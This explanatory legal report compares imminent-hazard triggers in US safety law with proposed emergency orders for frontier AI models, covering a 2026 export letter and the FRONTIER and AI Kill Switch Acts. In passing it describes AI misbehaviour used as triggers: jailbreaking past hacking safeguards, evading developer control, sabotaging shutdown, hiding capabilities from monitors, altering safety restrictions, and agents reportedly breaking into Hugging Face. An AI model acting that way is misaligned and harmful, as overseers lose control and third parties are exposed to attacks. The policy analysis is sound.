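# Imminent-hazard standards in US safety law as models for emergency orders on AI

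## What is an emergency safety order, and what does its trigger have to settle?

An emergency safety order is an order by a government agency that takes effect before the person or company it binds has had a full hearing. United States law provides for many of them. A federal inspector can clear miners out of a dangerous part of a mine, the Federal Aviation Administration can ground every aircraft of one design, and the Environmental Protection Agency can stop the sale of a pesticide. Congress created these powers in separate laws, each of which describes the danger in different words. A law's trigger is the wording that specifies what danger must exist, and who must determine that it exists, before the agency may use the power.

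In 2026 the question of emergency safety orders came up for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The triggers in older safety laws are the obvious examples to follow or avoid. Comparing them requires knowing something about how an agency acts when there is no emergency.

### How an agency normally acts

Federal agencies have only the powers that Congress gives them. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute that governs how most of them work, bars an agency from imposing a sanction or issuing a substantive order except within its jurisdiction and as the law authorises (5 U.S.C. § 558(b)). Within those limits, an agency that wants to change someone's conduct can write a rule, issue an order or go to court.

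A rule governs future conduct, usually for a whole industry. The agency publishes a notice of the proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and cites its legal authority. Anyone interested may send in data, views or arguments, and the agency has to consider them before it publishes the final text with a short statement of the rule's basis and purpose. The rule ordinarily takes effect at least thirty days later. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) explains that regulations made this way can carry the force of law. The procedure gives the people affected fair warning and helps the agency catch its own mistakes, but a contested rule often takes more than a year.

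An order decides the case of a particular party. The most formal procedure resembles a trial, with agency lawyers facing the accused company before an administrative law judge. Harrington and Sheffner (2021), in *Informal Administrative Adjudication*, found that the vast majority of agency decisions depart from this model. An agency can grant disability benefits, for example, without a hearing, a lawyer or a judge (*Adjudication*, a free law text from Open Casebook). The trial-type hearing applies where a statute requires it, according to *Best Practices for Adjudication Not Involving an Evidentiary Hearing* (2023), a report for ACUS, the government's advisory body on agency procedure. The Constitution also gives hearing rights to people whose property or livelihood is at stake, and a hearing it requires must be fair and held before an impartial tribunal (*Procedural Due Process*, an online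 commentary from Justia). An agency that wants to close a business would therefore normally hear the owner before the closure takes effect.

The agency's remaining option is to sue, asking a federal judge for an injunction, which is a court order to do or stop doing something. A judge can act within days or even hours if the agency shows enough urgency, but the agency has to convince the judge. Under some safety laws, this is the agency's only option in an emergency.

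### What an emergency order changes

An emergency order takes effect before the hearing, reversing the usual sequence, as a banking case shows. In December 1986 a federal grand jury indicted the president of a small bank in Kanawha, Iowa, for making false statements to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the agency that insures bank deposits. On 20 January 1987 the FDIC suspended him without first giving him a hearing. He received the order on 26 January, asked for a hearing four days later and was given a hearing date of 18 February. The statute gave the agency up to thirty days to hold the hearing and sixty more to decide, so he could have spent three months out of office before anyone ruled on his objections.

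He sued, and a district court blocked the suspension. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988). Due process, the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of fair procedure, ordinarily requires a hearing before the government takes someone's liberty or property. The Court allowed the government to act before a hearing only in limited cases that demand prompt action, where an important government interest is at stake, the agency has substantial assurance that its action is not baseless, and a prompt hearing follows.

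From 1966, an earlier version of the same banking law let regulators suspend an indicted banker without ever giving him a hearing. A court held in 1976 that he had a right to a prompt hearing afterwards, and stressed that the statute gave officials no standards for deciding whom to suspend. Congress responded in 1978 by adding both a hearing and a trigger. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association, Inc* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Interior Secretary's power to stop surface coal mining immediately. The Court relied on the prompt hearing that mine operators could get, and also on "objective criteria" in the statute and regulations, which it thought specific enough to control officials and reduce the risk of a mistaken closure. A vague trigger is harder to defend because it offers less of that protection.

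### Two general exceptions for urgent cases

Two provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) let agencies in any field act faster by skipping a step when they use a power that another statute has already given them. Neither provision gives an agency the power to stop anything.

One concerns rules. Section 553(b)(B) (U.S. Code, 2014) lets an agency skip notice and comment when it "for good cause finds" that they are "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". The agency must include the finding and brief reasons in the rule. A similar finding lets it drop the thirty-day wait before a rule takes effect. Agencies often use the good cause exception, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025) documents. Between 2003 and 2010, they published about 35% of major rules (roughly, those with a yearly economic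 effect of $100 million or more) without a prior proposal, and cited good cause for about 77% of those. More than a quarter of all major rules in that period therefore relied on the exception.

Many of these were interim final rules, which are binding on publication, with comments accepted afterwards. Emergency orders follow the same sequence and carry the same risk that a temporary measure will stay in place. Agencies never responded to the comments on roughly a third of the major interim rules in that period. A later count found that 69% of interim rules under President Obama, and 82% in the first Trump administration, never got a final version to replace them.

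Courts nonetheless construe good cause narrowly, and public safety is among the grounds on which agencies have won. In 1995 the Federal Aviation Administration successfully defended helicopter safety rules it had imposed without notice because of seven fatal accidents in the previous nine months. In 2022 the Supreme Court accepted an emergency health rule against a surge of COVID-19 that officials expected but had not yet seen. The harm may therefore lie in the future, but the agency's record must contain evidence of it. The Congressional Research Service quotes one appeals court's demand for "something specific that illustrates a particular harm" from following the ordinary procedure. Courts have rejected speculation and general appeals to the safety purpose of the statute. An agency's own delay can also defeat the claim. The Federal Aviation Administration lost a 1989 case after taking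 two years to issue supposedly urgent rules, although the Supreme Court did not hold the two months spent preparing the COVID-19 rule against officials.

Courts sometimes let an agency act without advance notice because the notice itself would cause harm. In the oil crisis of the 1970s, they let the government control prices without warning because producers who heard of a coming price increase would have held back crude oil. Federal energy regulators later made a similar argument, that developers would rush to build before stricter permit rules took effect. They lost because they had no evidence that developers could or would move that fast.

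The other exception, in section 558(c), concerns licences, which the APA defines broadly to include permits, certificates, registrations and most other official permissions. Before an agency starts proceedings to suspend or revoke a licence, it ordinarily has to give the holder written notice of the facts and a chance to come into compliance. It may omit both if the violation was wilful or if "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise". The exception doesn't apply to somebody who needs no licence. The quoted phrase is also a very vague trigger because it doesn't specify a probability, time limit or degree of harm, so the statutes that grant emergency powers have to do so.

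### Six points that every trigger settles

In a hypothetical case, a tank of toxic liquid stands behind a factory, with sixty houses downwind. The gauge reading has dropped slightly over three days, and an inspector smells the chemical near a weld, though her instruments detect nothing unusual. The factory's engineer estimates a one-in-twenty chance that the weld will burst within the next month. If it does, the vapour could kill people in the nearest houses. Draining the tank would cost the owner $200,000 a day in lost production, and the agency cannot hold an ordinary hearing for six weeks.

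Two imaginary statutes let the agency order the tank drained at once. If a real statute leaves one of the six points open, the agency or a court has to settle it.

| Point | What it settles | Strict wording | Loose wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | Whether the danger must exist or might exist | The tank "is" leaking | The tank "may be" leaking |
| Likelihood | How probable the harm must be | The leak "will probably" injure someone | The leak "could" injure someone |
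| Timing | How soon the harm must threaten | Before a hearing can take place | At any time |
| Severity | How bad the harm must be | Death or serious injury | Any harm to health |
| Cost | Whether the price of acting counts | The danger must outweigh the cost of the halt | The agency ignores cost |
| Decision and evidence | Who decides, and on what proof | The head of the agency, on recorded measurements | Any inspector, on reasonable belief |

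Under the strict statute the agency can do nothing yet. The danger is soon enough and grave enough, but no measurement confirms a leak. Even if the inspector came back and found a puddle, the order would fail on likelihood, because one in twenty is far short of "probably". It might also fail on cost. If the agency expected five deaths from a burst weld and valued preventing each at $12 million, the expected loss would be a twentieth of $60 million, or $3 million, which is less than the $8.4 million cost of a six-week halt. Many people would still want the tank drained, and a legislator who agreed would have to leave out the cost test.

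Under the loose statute, the inspector can order the tank drained that afternoon based on the smell. She could also order a sound tank drained, and its owner would lose $200,000 a day until someone heard the objection.

Certainty and likelihood are easy to confuse. Certainty is about whether the tank is leaking, and likelihood is about whether a leak would hurt someone. A statute can require proof of the leak but accept a small chance of injury, or it can accept a suspected leak if a real one would almost surely hurt people. Drafters often use the single word "may" for both, and judges then have to work out how much it covers.

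The Iowa banker's case shows how easily a trigger worded with "may" can be met. The 1978 trigger allowed suspension if his continued service "may pose a threat" to depositors or "may threaten to impair" public confidence. The U.S. Supreme Court remarked that this test would "appear to be easily satisfied" for bankers charged with dishonesty, and it expected decisions not to suspend to be the exception. The suspension survived largely because a grand jury, which is independent of the FDIC, had already found probable cause to believe that he had committed a felony. A drafter can therefore set a low threshold for the likelihood of harm but a strict one for the evidence behind the order. For instance, a statute could let an agency drain a tank because it might injure someone, but only after an outside engineer has certified that a weld is defective.

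Wording that makes an order easy to issue can also make it hard to lift, because the trigger still applies after the order is issued. At his hearing, the banker had to show that his service did not pose, or was not likely to pose, a threat, and the Court assumed that the agency could leave the suspension in place if it was in doubt.

### The AI terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. One 2026 bill, the FRONTIER Act, would set the threshold at more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training. In training, a developer runs enormous amounts of data through the model on thousands of specialised chips, often for months, and adjusts the model step by step to improve its output. The result is a set of weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, which anyone who has them can copy like any other file. Deployment means giving outsiders access, either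 through an online service or by publishing the weights. Internal use is the developer's own use of the model, for example to write software or run experiments, and it can happen before deployment or without it. An official might want to halt any of these activities because of a capability-based hazard, a danger inferred from what the model can do in tests before it has harmed anyone. The engineer in the invented case can base the estimate of one in twenty on the history of similar welds, but a tester who finds that a new model can break into computer networks has much less of a record from which to estimate how often it would.

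## What powers to halt an AI model does the US government have or propose?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department responded to a hazard of this kind by sending one company a letter about exports. That night the company switched off two frontier models for all customers worldwide. Congress had passed no law for halting an AI model, so the department relied on a law governing the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad. By late July, House members had drafted two bills to create emergency orders for AI.

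### The export letter of June 2026

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, had intended Mythos 5, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, only for government bodies and selected partners. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a public version with safeguards against use in hacking. At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

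Lutnick had sent an is-informed letter, which notifies a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security uses these letters because they bind at once, without notice and comment. According to Just Security, an online law journal, the department had used them fairly regularly to restrict exports of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to China. Lutnick's letter required a licence before Anthropic could provide either model to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The letter therefore also covered Anthropic's own engineers who were not citizens or permanent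 residents. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and set no end date.

The letter left Americans free to use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality at short notice. It therefore disabled the two models for everyone and kept its others running. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the staff restriction could also shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. If there had been a hearing first, Anthropic could have explained both difficulties.

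Lutnick cited two sources of authority. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert consulted for Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) believed the department had never used that power before. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the bureau require a licence where there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

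The trigger here is "unacceptable risk," which sets no probability, time limit or standard of proof. Lutnick mentioned the risk of diversion in his letter but gave no evidence for it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* observes that he also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

### What the two sides disagreed about

The factual dispute concerned a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the government's side. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government (reportedly Amazon) had shown that it could get past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when the company refused.

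Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said it had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if the government applied the same standard to every developer, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments". More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

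Neither side published enough for an outsider to judge the jailbreak, which mattered more because the two were already in dispute. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. Rozenshtein noted reports that officials had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. With such a loose standard for acting and no published findings, nobody outside the department could tell whether it had acted for safety or in reprisal.

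### Whether using a model is an export

The main legal question was whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner uses Fable 5 over the internet, since the user sends questions and gets answers while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the bureau had taken the view that remote access to cloud software is not an export unless technology or source code is transferred, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring such access under export control, a bill that would have little purpose if the department already had that power.

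Harvard Law Review suggested that the department might reply by pointing to distillation, in which outsiders put huge numbers of questions to a model and train their own on the answers, so that access could amount to a slow transfer of the technology. But the export rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a program's object code, the version a computer runs, as a deemed export, although a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. Rozenshtein suggested instead that a model's answer might qualify as technology if it helped someone build a cyberweapon, because the regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items. Lutnick's letter, however, restricted the models themselves and identified no particular outputs.

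On 18 June four members of Congress asked Lutnick twelve questions in a letter posted by Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem and what it would take to lift the restriction. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in section 4817. S&P Global (2026) reported that the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law required none.

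On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company and Anthropic customer, sued in federal court in Washington to have the order set aside, The Next Web (2026) reported. By then Anthropic's staff had been meeting officials. On 26 June Lutnick allowed named organisations and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees, to use Mythos 5 again without a licence. Fable 5 stayed under restriction, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, citing the bureau's evaluation of the diversion risks they "now presented", in a statement carried by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The shutdown had lasted 18 days.

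Officials can also slow a release without issuing an order. An executive order of 2 June set up voluntary cooperation between developers and the government. Mayer Brown reports that on 26 June another developer launched its new models to a small group of partners first because the government had asked it to. No set condition has to be met before officials make such a request, and the developer has no order to appeal.

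### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had signed the letter to Lutnick, introduced the FRONTIER Act five weeks after the letter. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader Great American AI Act. Most of the FRONTIER Act deals with safety plans, audits and public reporting. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the text posted by Rep. Trahan's office (2026).

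The trigger is a definition inside another definition. An imminent catastrophic risk is "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a model will materially contribute to a disaster in a single incident. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, and it must involve the model doing at least one of these things:

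- giving help that is not publicly available in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Read together, the bill's definitions require the Secretary to find a present or impending *risk* of a disaster, even if the disaster itself is not impending. Suppose testers conclude that a model would give an amateur real help in making a pathogen, but that any attack would take three years to prepare. On a literal reading, the risk is already present, so the Secretary could act immediately. The developer would reply that Congress must have meant the word "imminent" to exclude something. It could add that the bill lets the Secretary skip advance notice when "the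 imminence of the catastrophic risk" leaves no time for it, which implies that some qualifying risks are less urgent than others. A court could accept either reading.

The bill also leaves room for argument over what counts as "publicly available". Anthropic's main defence in June was that rival models could find the same flaws, and a developer could similarly argue that help from a rival's public model is already publicly available. But a separate exclusion for public information applies only if people can get it from a source other than a foundation model, the bill's term for a general-purpose AI model. The Secretary could cite that exclusion to argue that Congress did not want developers to justify one dangerous model by pointing to another.

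### From a provisional order to a court

The FRONTIER Act would have the Secretary begin with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination that the trigger is met. Before issuing the order, the Secretary must give the developer notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard. The Secretary may skip these steps if the danger leaves no time for them, but must serve written reasons with the order and give the developer a prompt chance to fix the problem afterwards.

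A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has thirty days to hold it and decide. At the hearing the Secretary must hand over all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. These deadlines are shorter than those in the banking law in *Mallen*, and the burden of proof falls on the government instead of the person subject to the order. However, the hearing officer may be someone the Secretary has chosen.

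To extend the halt, the Secretary must issue a final order, which requires a full written finding and can't be issued until the hearing is decided or the time to request one has passed. If a developer asks for a hearing on day ten and the Secretary takes the full thirty days, five days remain to issue the final order before the provisional one lapses. The Secretary may not issue a second provisional order unless the facts have materially changed. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal requires a new finding on the facts at that date.

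Courts may not review a provisional order until there is a final order, except on a claim that the section or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. A developer could therefore lose up to 45 days of business without a judge considering whether the danger was real. Read literally, the section would rule out that review entirely if the Secretary let a provisional order lapse without issuing a final one. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within ten days and may overturn the order if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

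The bill's terms for ending an order are more generous than the June letter's. Each order must state the criteria for lifting it and describe any corrective action that would remove the danger. The Secretary must lift the order once those criteria are met or the activity would no longer present the risk, and must answer a developer's application within 14 days. These clauses address several of the questions Obernolte and his colleagues had asked Lutnick.

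The bill also makes section 8 the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the President, may restrict a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other action on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to stop it. Whether this would have blocked the June letter is uncertain and would depend on how willing a court was to question the stated reason. Lutnick's stated ground was diversion to foreign military intelligence, and an official could cite that ground again. But the clause covers action taken "in substantial part" because of catastrophic risk, so a developer could argue that the diversion theory was a pretext for stopping a model that helps people make cyberweapons.

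### The AI Kill Switch Act's trigger

The text of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), posted by Rep. Lieu's office, dates from 13 July. Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had also signed the letter to Lutnick. The bill would give the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the federal cybersecurity agency. The Secretary could act only after determining that a "covered incident has occurred". Four kinds of event would count, provided they happened outside structured testing:

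- a system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- it hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it enters a "loss-of-control scenario", in which it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

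Only the second of these requires anyone to have been harmed. The bill's examples of loss of control include a system that alters safety restrictions without permission, so a programming assistant that changed a file it had no authority to touch, just to finish a routine job, could meet the trigger. But the Secretary may order only action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. A small lapse might justify suspending one account, and a serious one shutting down the whole system.

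A danger found only in testing cannot meet this trigger, however serious it is. If testers found that a model could design a pathogen, the Secretary would have no power to act until something had gone wrong in real use. The jailbreak behind the June letter would probably not have counted either, because Anthropic and Sacks both described it as a demonstration by a tester. The bill does ask the Secretary to consider requiring companies to be able to slow or suspend a system on evidence of a "credible risk" of an incident, but the Secretary could order a halt only after an incident.

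The company gets no notice or hearing before an order. It has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary has five days to answer, after which the request counts as refused. The company also has 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, to review the order. The bill does not require it to wait for the Secretary's answer first, so it could reach a judge sooner than under the FRONTIER Act. But the order has no expiry date, and the bill sets no conditions for lifting it. If the company missed the 60-day deadline, it would have to rely on the Secretary choosing to lift the order.

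The table sets the two bills and the June letter against the six points from the factory example.

| Point | June 2026 letter | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | A risk of diversion is enough | A foreseeable and material risk is enough | The incident must have occurred |
| Likelihood | "Unacceptable", with no figure | "Material", with no figure | No need to show that it could happen again |
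| Timing | No limit | The risk must be present or impending | No limit on how long ago the incident was |
| Severity | Use by military intelligence | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | Ten deaths or $100 million in damage for one kind of incident; no harm needed for the others |
| Cost | Not part of the test | Not part of the test | Not part of the test, though the order must be proportionate to the incident |
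| Decision and evidence | Commerce Department, on evidence it did not publish | Secretary of Commerce, with a full written finding before a final order | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence |

### Support, doubts and the states

As of late August, the FRONTIER Act had not had a markup, the committee session where members amend a bill and vote on it. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was pressing for one in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). He also wanted to add language on containing AI systems, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

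Anthropic supports some power of this kind. Its June statement argued that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed letting the government block a model if outside assessors found that it posed unacceptable risks, with protections against political favouritism. Section 8 includes some of these features. The largest developers would have to hire licensed outside assessors, who must report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours, according to the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* on Rep. Trahan's website. However, the Secretary may issue a provisional order without such a report or any other technical assessment. The Secretary must consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security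 but doesn't need that official's agreement. A developer worried about favouritism would have to rely mainly on the written reasons, the hearing and the later court review.

Congress could also strengthen the export route by passing the Remote Access Security Act. The act deals with what counts as an export, so it would remove the strongest legal objection to the June letter but would not define the danger any more precisely.

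The FRONTIER Act would also bar states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, independent audits and incident reporting. Its sponsors say it targets laws in California, New York and Illinois. The barred requirements do not include emergency orders, and the "exclusive means" clause binds only federal officials. A state could still try to halt a model under a law that applies to businesses generally, but it could not require its own safety approval before release.

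## How near must the harm be under "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment"?

The FRONTIER Act's trigger is an "imminent" catastrophic risk, but the bill doesn't specify whether the disaster itself has to be near. Courts have faced the same question for more than forty years under two hazardous waste laws. The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA) of 1976 controls how people handle and dump waste. The Superfund law of 1980 (the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act, or CERCLA) covers the cleanup of places from which hazardous substances have escaped or might escape. Both let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) act on an "imminent and substantial endangerment". Judges have concluded that the harm can be decades away as long as the threat exists now.

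### Nearly the same words in two laws

Section 7003 of RCRA, titled *Imminent hazard* in the U.S. Code, applies when the EPA's Administrator receives evidence that the handling or disposal of waste "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment to health or the environment". The Administrator can then ask a federal court to stop the activity or make those responsible deal with it. After notifying the state concerned, the Administrator can also issue an order directly, and the section does not require a hearing first. Under the statute's text, anyone who disobeys the order can be fined up to $5,000 a day.

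Section 106 of CERCLA (*Abatement actions* in the U.S. Code) gives the President a similar power, which the EPA exercises in practice. The President must determine that there "may be" an imminent and substantial endangerment because of an actual or threatened release of a hazardous substance from a facility. A threatened release is enough, so the substance need not have leaked yet. The fine is higher, at up to $25,000 a day, but it applies only to someone who disobeys "without sufficient cause". Someone who obeys can later ask the government's cleanup fund to repay the reasonable costs with interest, but must prove that they were not liable for the cleanup or that the work the government chose was arbitrary. Because a company can recover money it spent on a mistaken order, a low threshold for issuing orders is easier to defend.

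In 1984 Congress added section 7002(a)(1)(B) to RCRA. It lets any person sue over waste that meets the section 7003 test, normally after giving 90 days' notice, unless the EPA or the state is already diligently pursuing its own case. Many of the leading decisions on "imminent and substantial endangerment" come from these citizen suits, in which a judge hears both sides before ordering a cleanup.

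### From "is presenting" to "may present"

The 1976 version of section 7003 let the EPA sue only where the disposal of waste "is presenting" an imminent and substantial endangerment. In October 1980 Congress replaced those words with "may present" and, in the same amendment, gave the agency the power to issue orders. The change in wording mainly concerned how certain the danger had to be. Under the old wording the EPA had to prove that the danger existed, which is difficult when the waste is underground, because drums can leak for years before anyone tests a well.

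In 1978 attention turned to Love Canal, a chemical dump in Niagara Falls, New York, that had taken no waste since 1953. The EPA came to think that hundreds of other sites might pose similar dangers, and it regarded section 7003 as the only part of RCRA that reached abandoned ones. In *Maine People's Alliance v. Mallinckrodt, Inc.* (2006), the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, concluded that the 1980 amendment "fundamentally altered" how people understood section 7003. The court relied on what Congress heard and wrote in 1983 and 1984 while preparing the citizen-suit provision, including a Justice Department official's description of section 7003 as "loosely worded" and as conveying extraordinary enforcement powers. Testimony from three years after the amendment is indirect evidence of why Congress changed the words, but it shows that Congress knew how broad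 they had become when it copied them into the citizen-suit provision.

The EPA relied on this wording in a case about a landfill in Pleasantville, New Jersey, whose operators had accepted millions of gallons of chemical waste in the early 1970s. By 1980 the chemicals had reached household wells and threatened Atlantic City's water supply. The trial judge agreed that the landfill posed an imminent and substantial danger but refused to order a study of it at the preliminary stage. In *United States v. Price* (1982), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, held that a judge could make the past and present owners pay for such a study and for a new water supply for people with contaminated wells. The court read "may" as deliberately expansive, intended to let judges remove any risk from toxic waste. A judge could therefore use an order to find out how serious a danger was.

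The change from "is" to "may" did not settle whether section 7003 required ongoing dumping. On 30 December 1982 a federal judge dismissed the EPA's suit against the operator of a closed landfill and the owner of the land, although chemicals were leaking from it into the groundwater. According to *RCRA's Imminent Hazard Provision and Inactive Hazardous Waste Dumps* (Reed 1983), this was the first decision to reject the use of section 7003 against an inactive dump. The Fourth Circuit reversed the dismissal in *United States v. Waste Industries, Inc* (1984), holding that the section is not limited to hazards from current human activity. Later that year Congress amended section 7003 to expressly cover "past or present" handling, so its use now depends on the condition of the site, even if all activity there has stopped.

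### "Endangerment" and the sliding scale

Before the 1980 amendment, two appeals courts had already decided how likely a harm must be to count as endangerment. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), makers of lead additives challenged an EPA rule that cut the amount of lead in petrol. They argued that the agency had to prove that lead from car exhausts would probably harm people. The D.C. Circuit disagreed. It reasoned that danger depends on both the probability and the severity of a harm, so a small chance of a grave harm can endanger the public, as can a large chance of a lesser one.

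Suppose one contaminant has a one in 200 chance of poisoning a reservoir that serves 100,000 people, and another has an even chance of poisoning a well that serves six. On average, the first would poison 500 people and the second three. A rule requiring probable harm would not protect the reservoir, though it might protect the well. The sliding scale avoids that result, although the court did not turn it into a formula.

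The other case arose on Lake Superior, where the Reserve Mining Company was discharging waste from iron-ore processing into water that Duluth and other towns drank. The waste contained fibres resembling asbestos, but medical science could not show that people who swallowed them would fall ill. In *Reserve Mining Co. v. EPA* (1975), the Eighth Circuit found a danger despite the low probability of harm and affirmed an injunction against the company. It modified the terms to give the company time to move its disposal on to land, in part because the probability was low.

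The sliding scale does not transfer perfectly to section 7003. As the First Circuit acknowledged, both courts were interpreting forms of the word "endanger" alone, and both suggested that "imminent and substantial endangerment" required more. Later cases, the most authoritative of which concerned a restaurant, therefore had to define the longer phrase.

### "Imminent": a threat now, a harm later

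In *Meghrig v. KFC Western Inc* (1996), the Supreme Court unanimously held that an endangerment is imminent under RCRA only if it "threaten[s] to occur immediately", a definition it took from a 1934 dictionary. KFC had discovered petroleum in the soil at one of its Los Angeles restaurants in 1988 and spent $211,000 removing it on the county's orders. Three years later it sued the land's previous owners, the Meghrigs, under RCRA's citizen-suit section to recover the money. The Court rejected the claim because the contaminated soil had already been removed and posed no threat when KFC sued.

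In the same paragraph, however, the Court approved a less demanding description from an earlier appeals court decision, that there must be "a threat which is present now", although people may not feel its effects until later. The dictionary definition suggests that the harm is about to happen, while this description sets no limit on the delay.

Lower courts reconcile the two by requiring the endangerment, but not the harm, to be imminent. The Tenth Circuit's *Crandall v. City and County of Denver* (2010) gives two examples. Chemicals buried today may take years to seep into drinking water, or a chemical may reach someone quickly but cause cancer only much later. In both examples the harm is distant, but the endangerment already exists because the process will lead to harm unless somebody interrupts it.

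If the liquid in the factory tank were waste and the weld were corroding so slowly that it would not burst for eight years, the EPA could argue that the endangerment had begun with the corrosion, so the agency would not have to wait until year seven to issue an order.

The First Circuit extended this reasoning considerably in a case about mercury pollution. Mallinckrodt owned a chemical plant on the Penobscot River in Maine from 1967 to 1982. The plant discharged tons of mercury-laden waste under Mallinckrodt and later owners before it closed in 2000. Two environmental groups sued over contamination downstream. Their main expert, the biologist Robert Livingston, thought it "highly likely" that the mercury was doing serious harm, but he admitted that he had not done the research to establish it. He said nobody could be sure "if there is a problem".

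The trial judge ruled that mercury in the mud was not enough by itself to show an endangerment. He examined data on mussels, lobsters, minnows, ospreys and eagles, and found that microbes were turning the mercury into methylmercury, a highly toxic form that was building up through the food web. The mud held five times as much mercury as mud in the Kennebec, a comparable river. On this evidence he ordered Mallinckrodt to pay for an independent study, whose laboratory work alone was likely to cost about $4 million.

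The First Circuit affirmed the order. It held that a "reasonable prospect" of future harm is sufficient if the threat is near-term and the potential harm is serious. As an example of a near-term threat, it gave a carcinogen released today that might cause cancer in twenty years. The court compared Livingston's findings to smoke that justified looking for a fire. The order matched the evidence well, because the groups had proved a serious uncertainty and the judge ordered the company to resolve it, but not yet to clean the river.

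### "Substantial": serious harm, with no fixed number

Most appeals courts take "substantial" to mean that the potential harm must be serious, but as of 2006 the Second Circuit had not adopted that reading. In *Dague v. City of Burlington* (1991), neighbours of a city landfill in Vermont complained of methane, blowing debris and hazardous waste, and the Second Circuit upheld a finding that the site was an imminent and substantial endangerment. According to a later account by the Third Circuit, it did so without considering any measurements of contamination.

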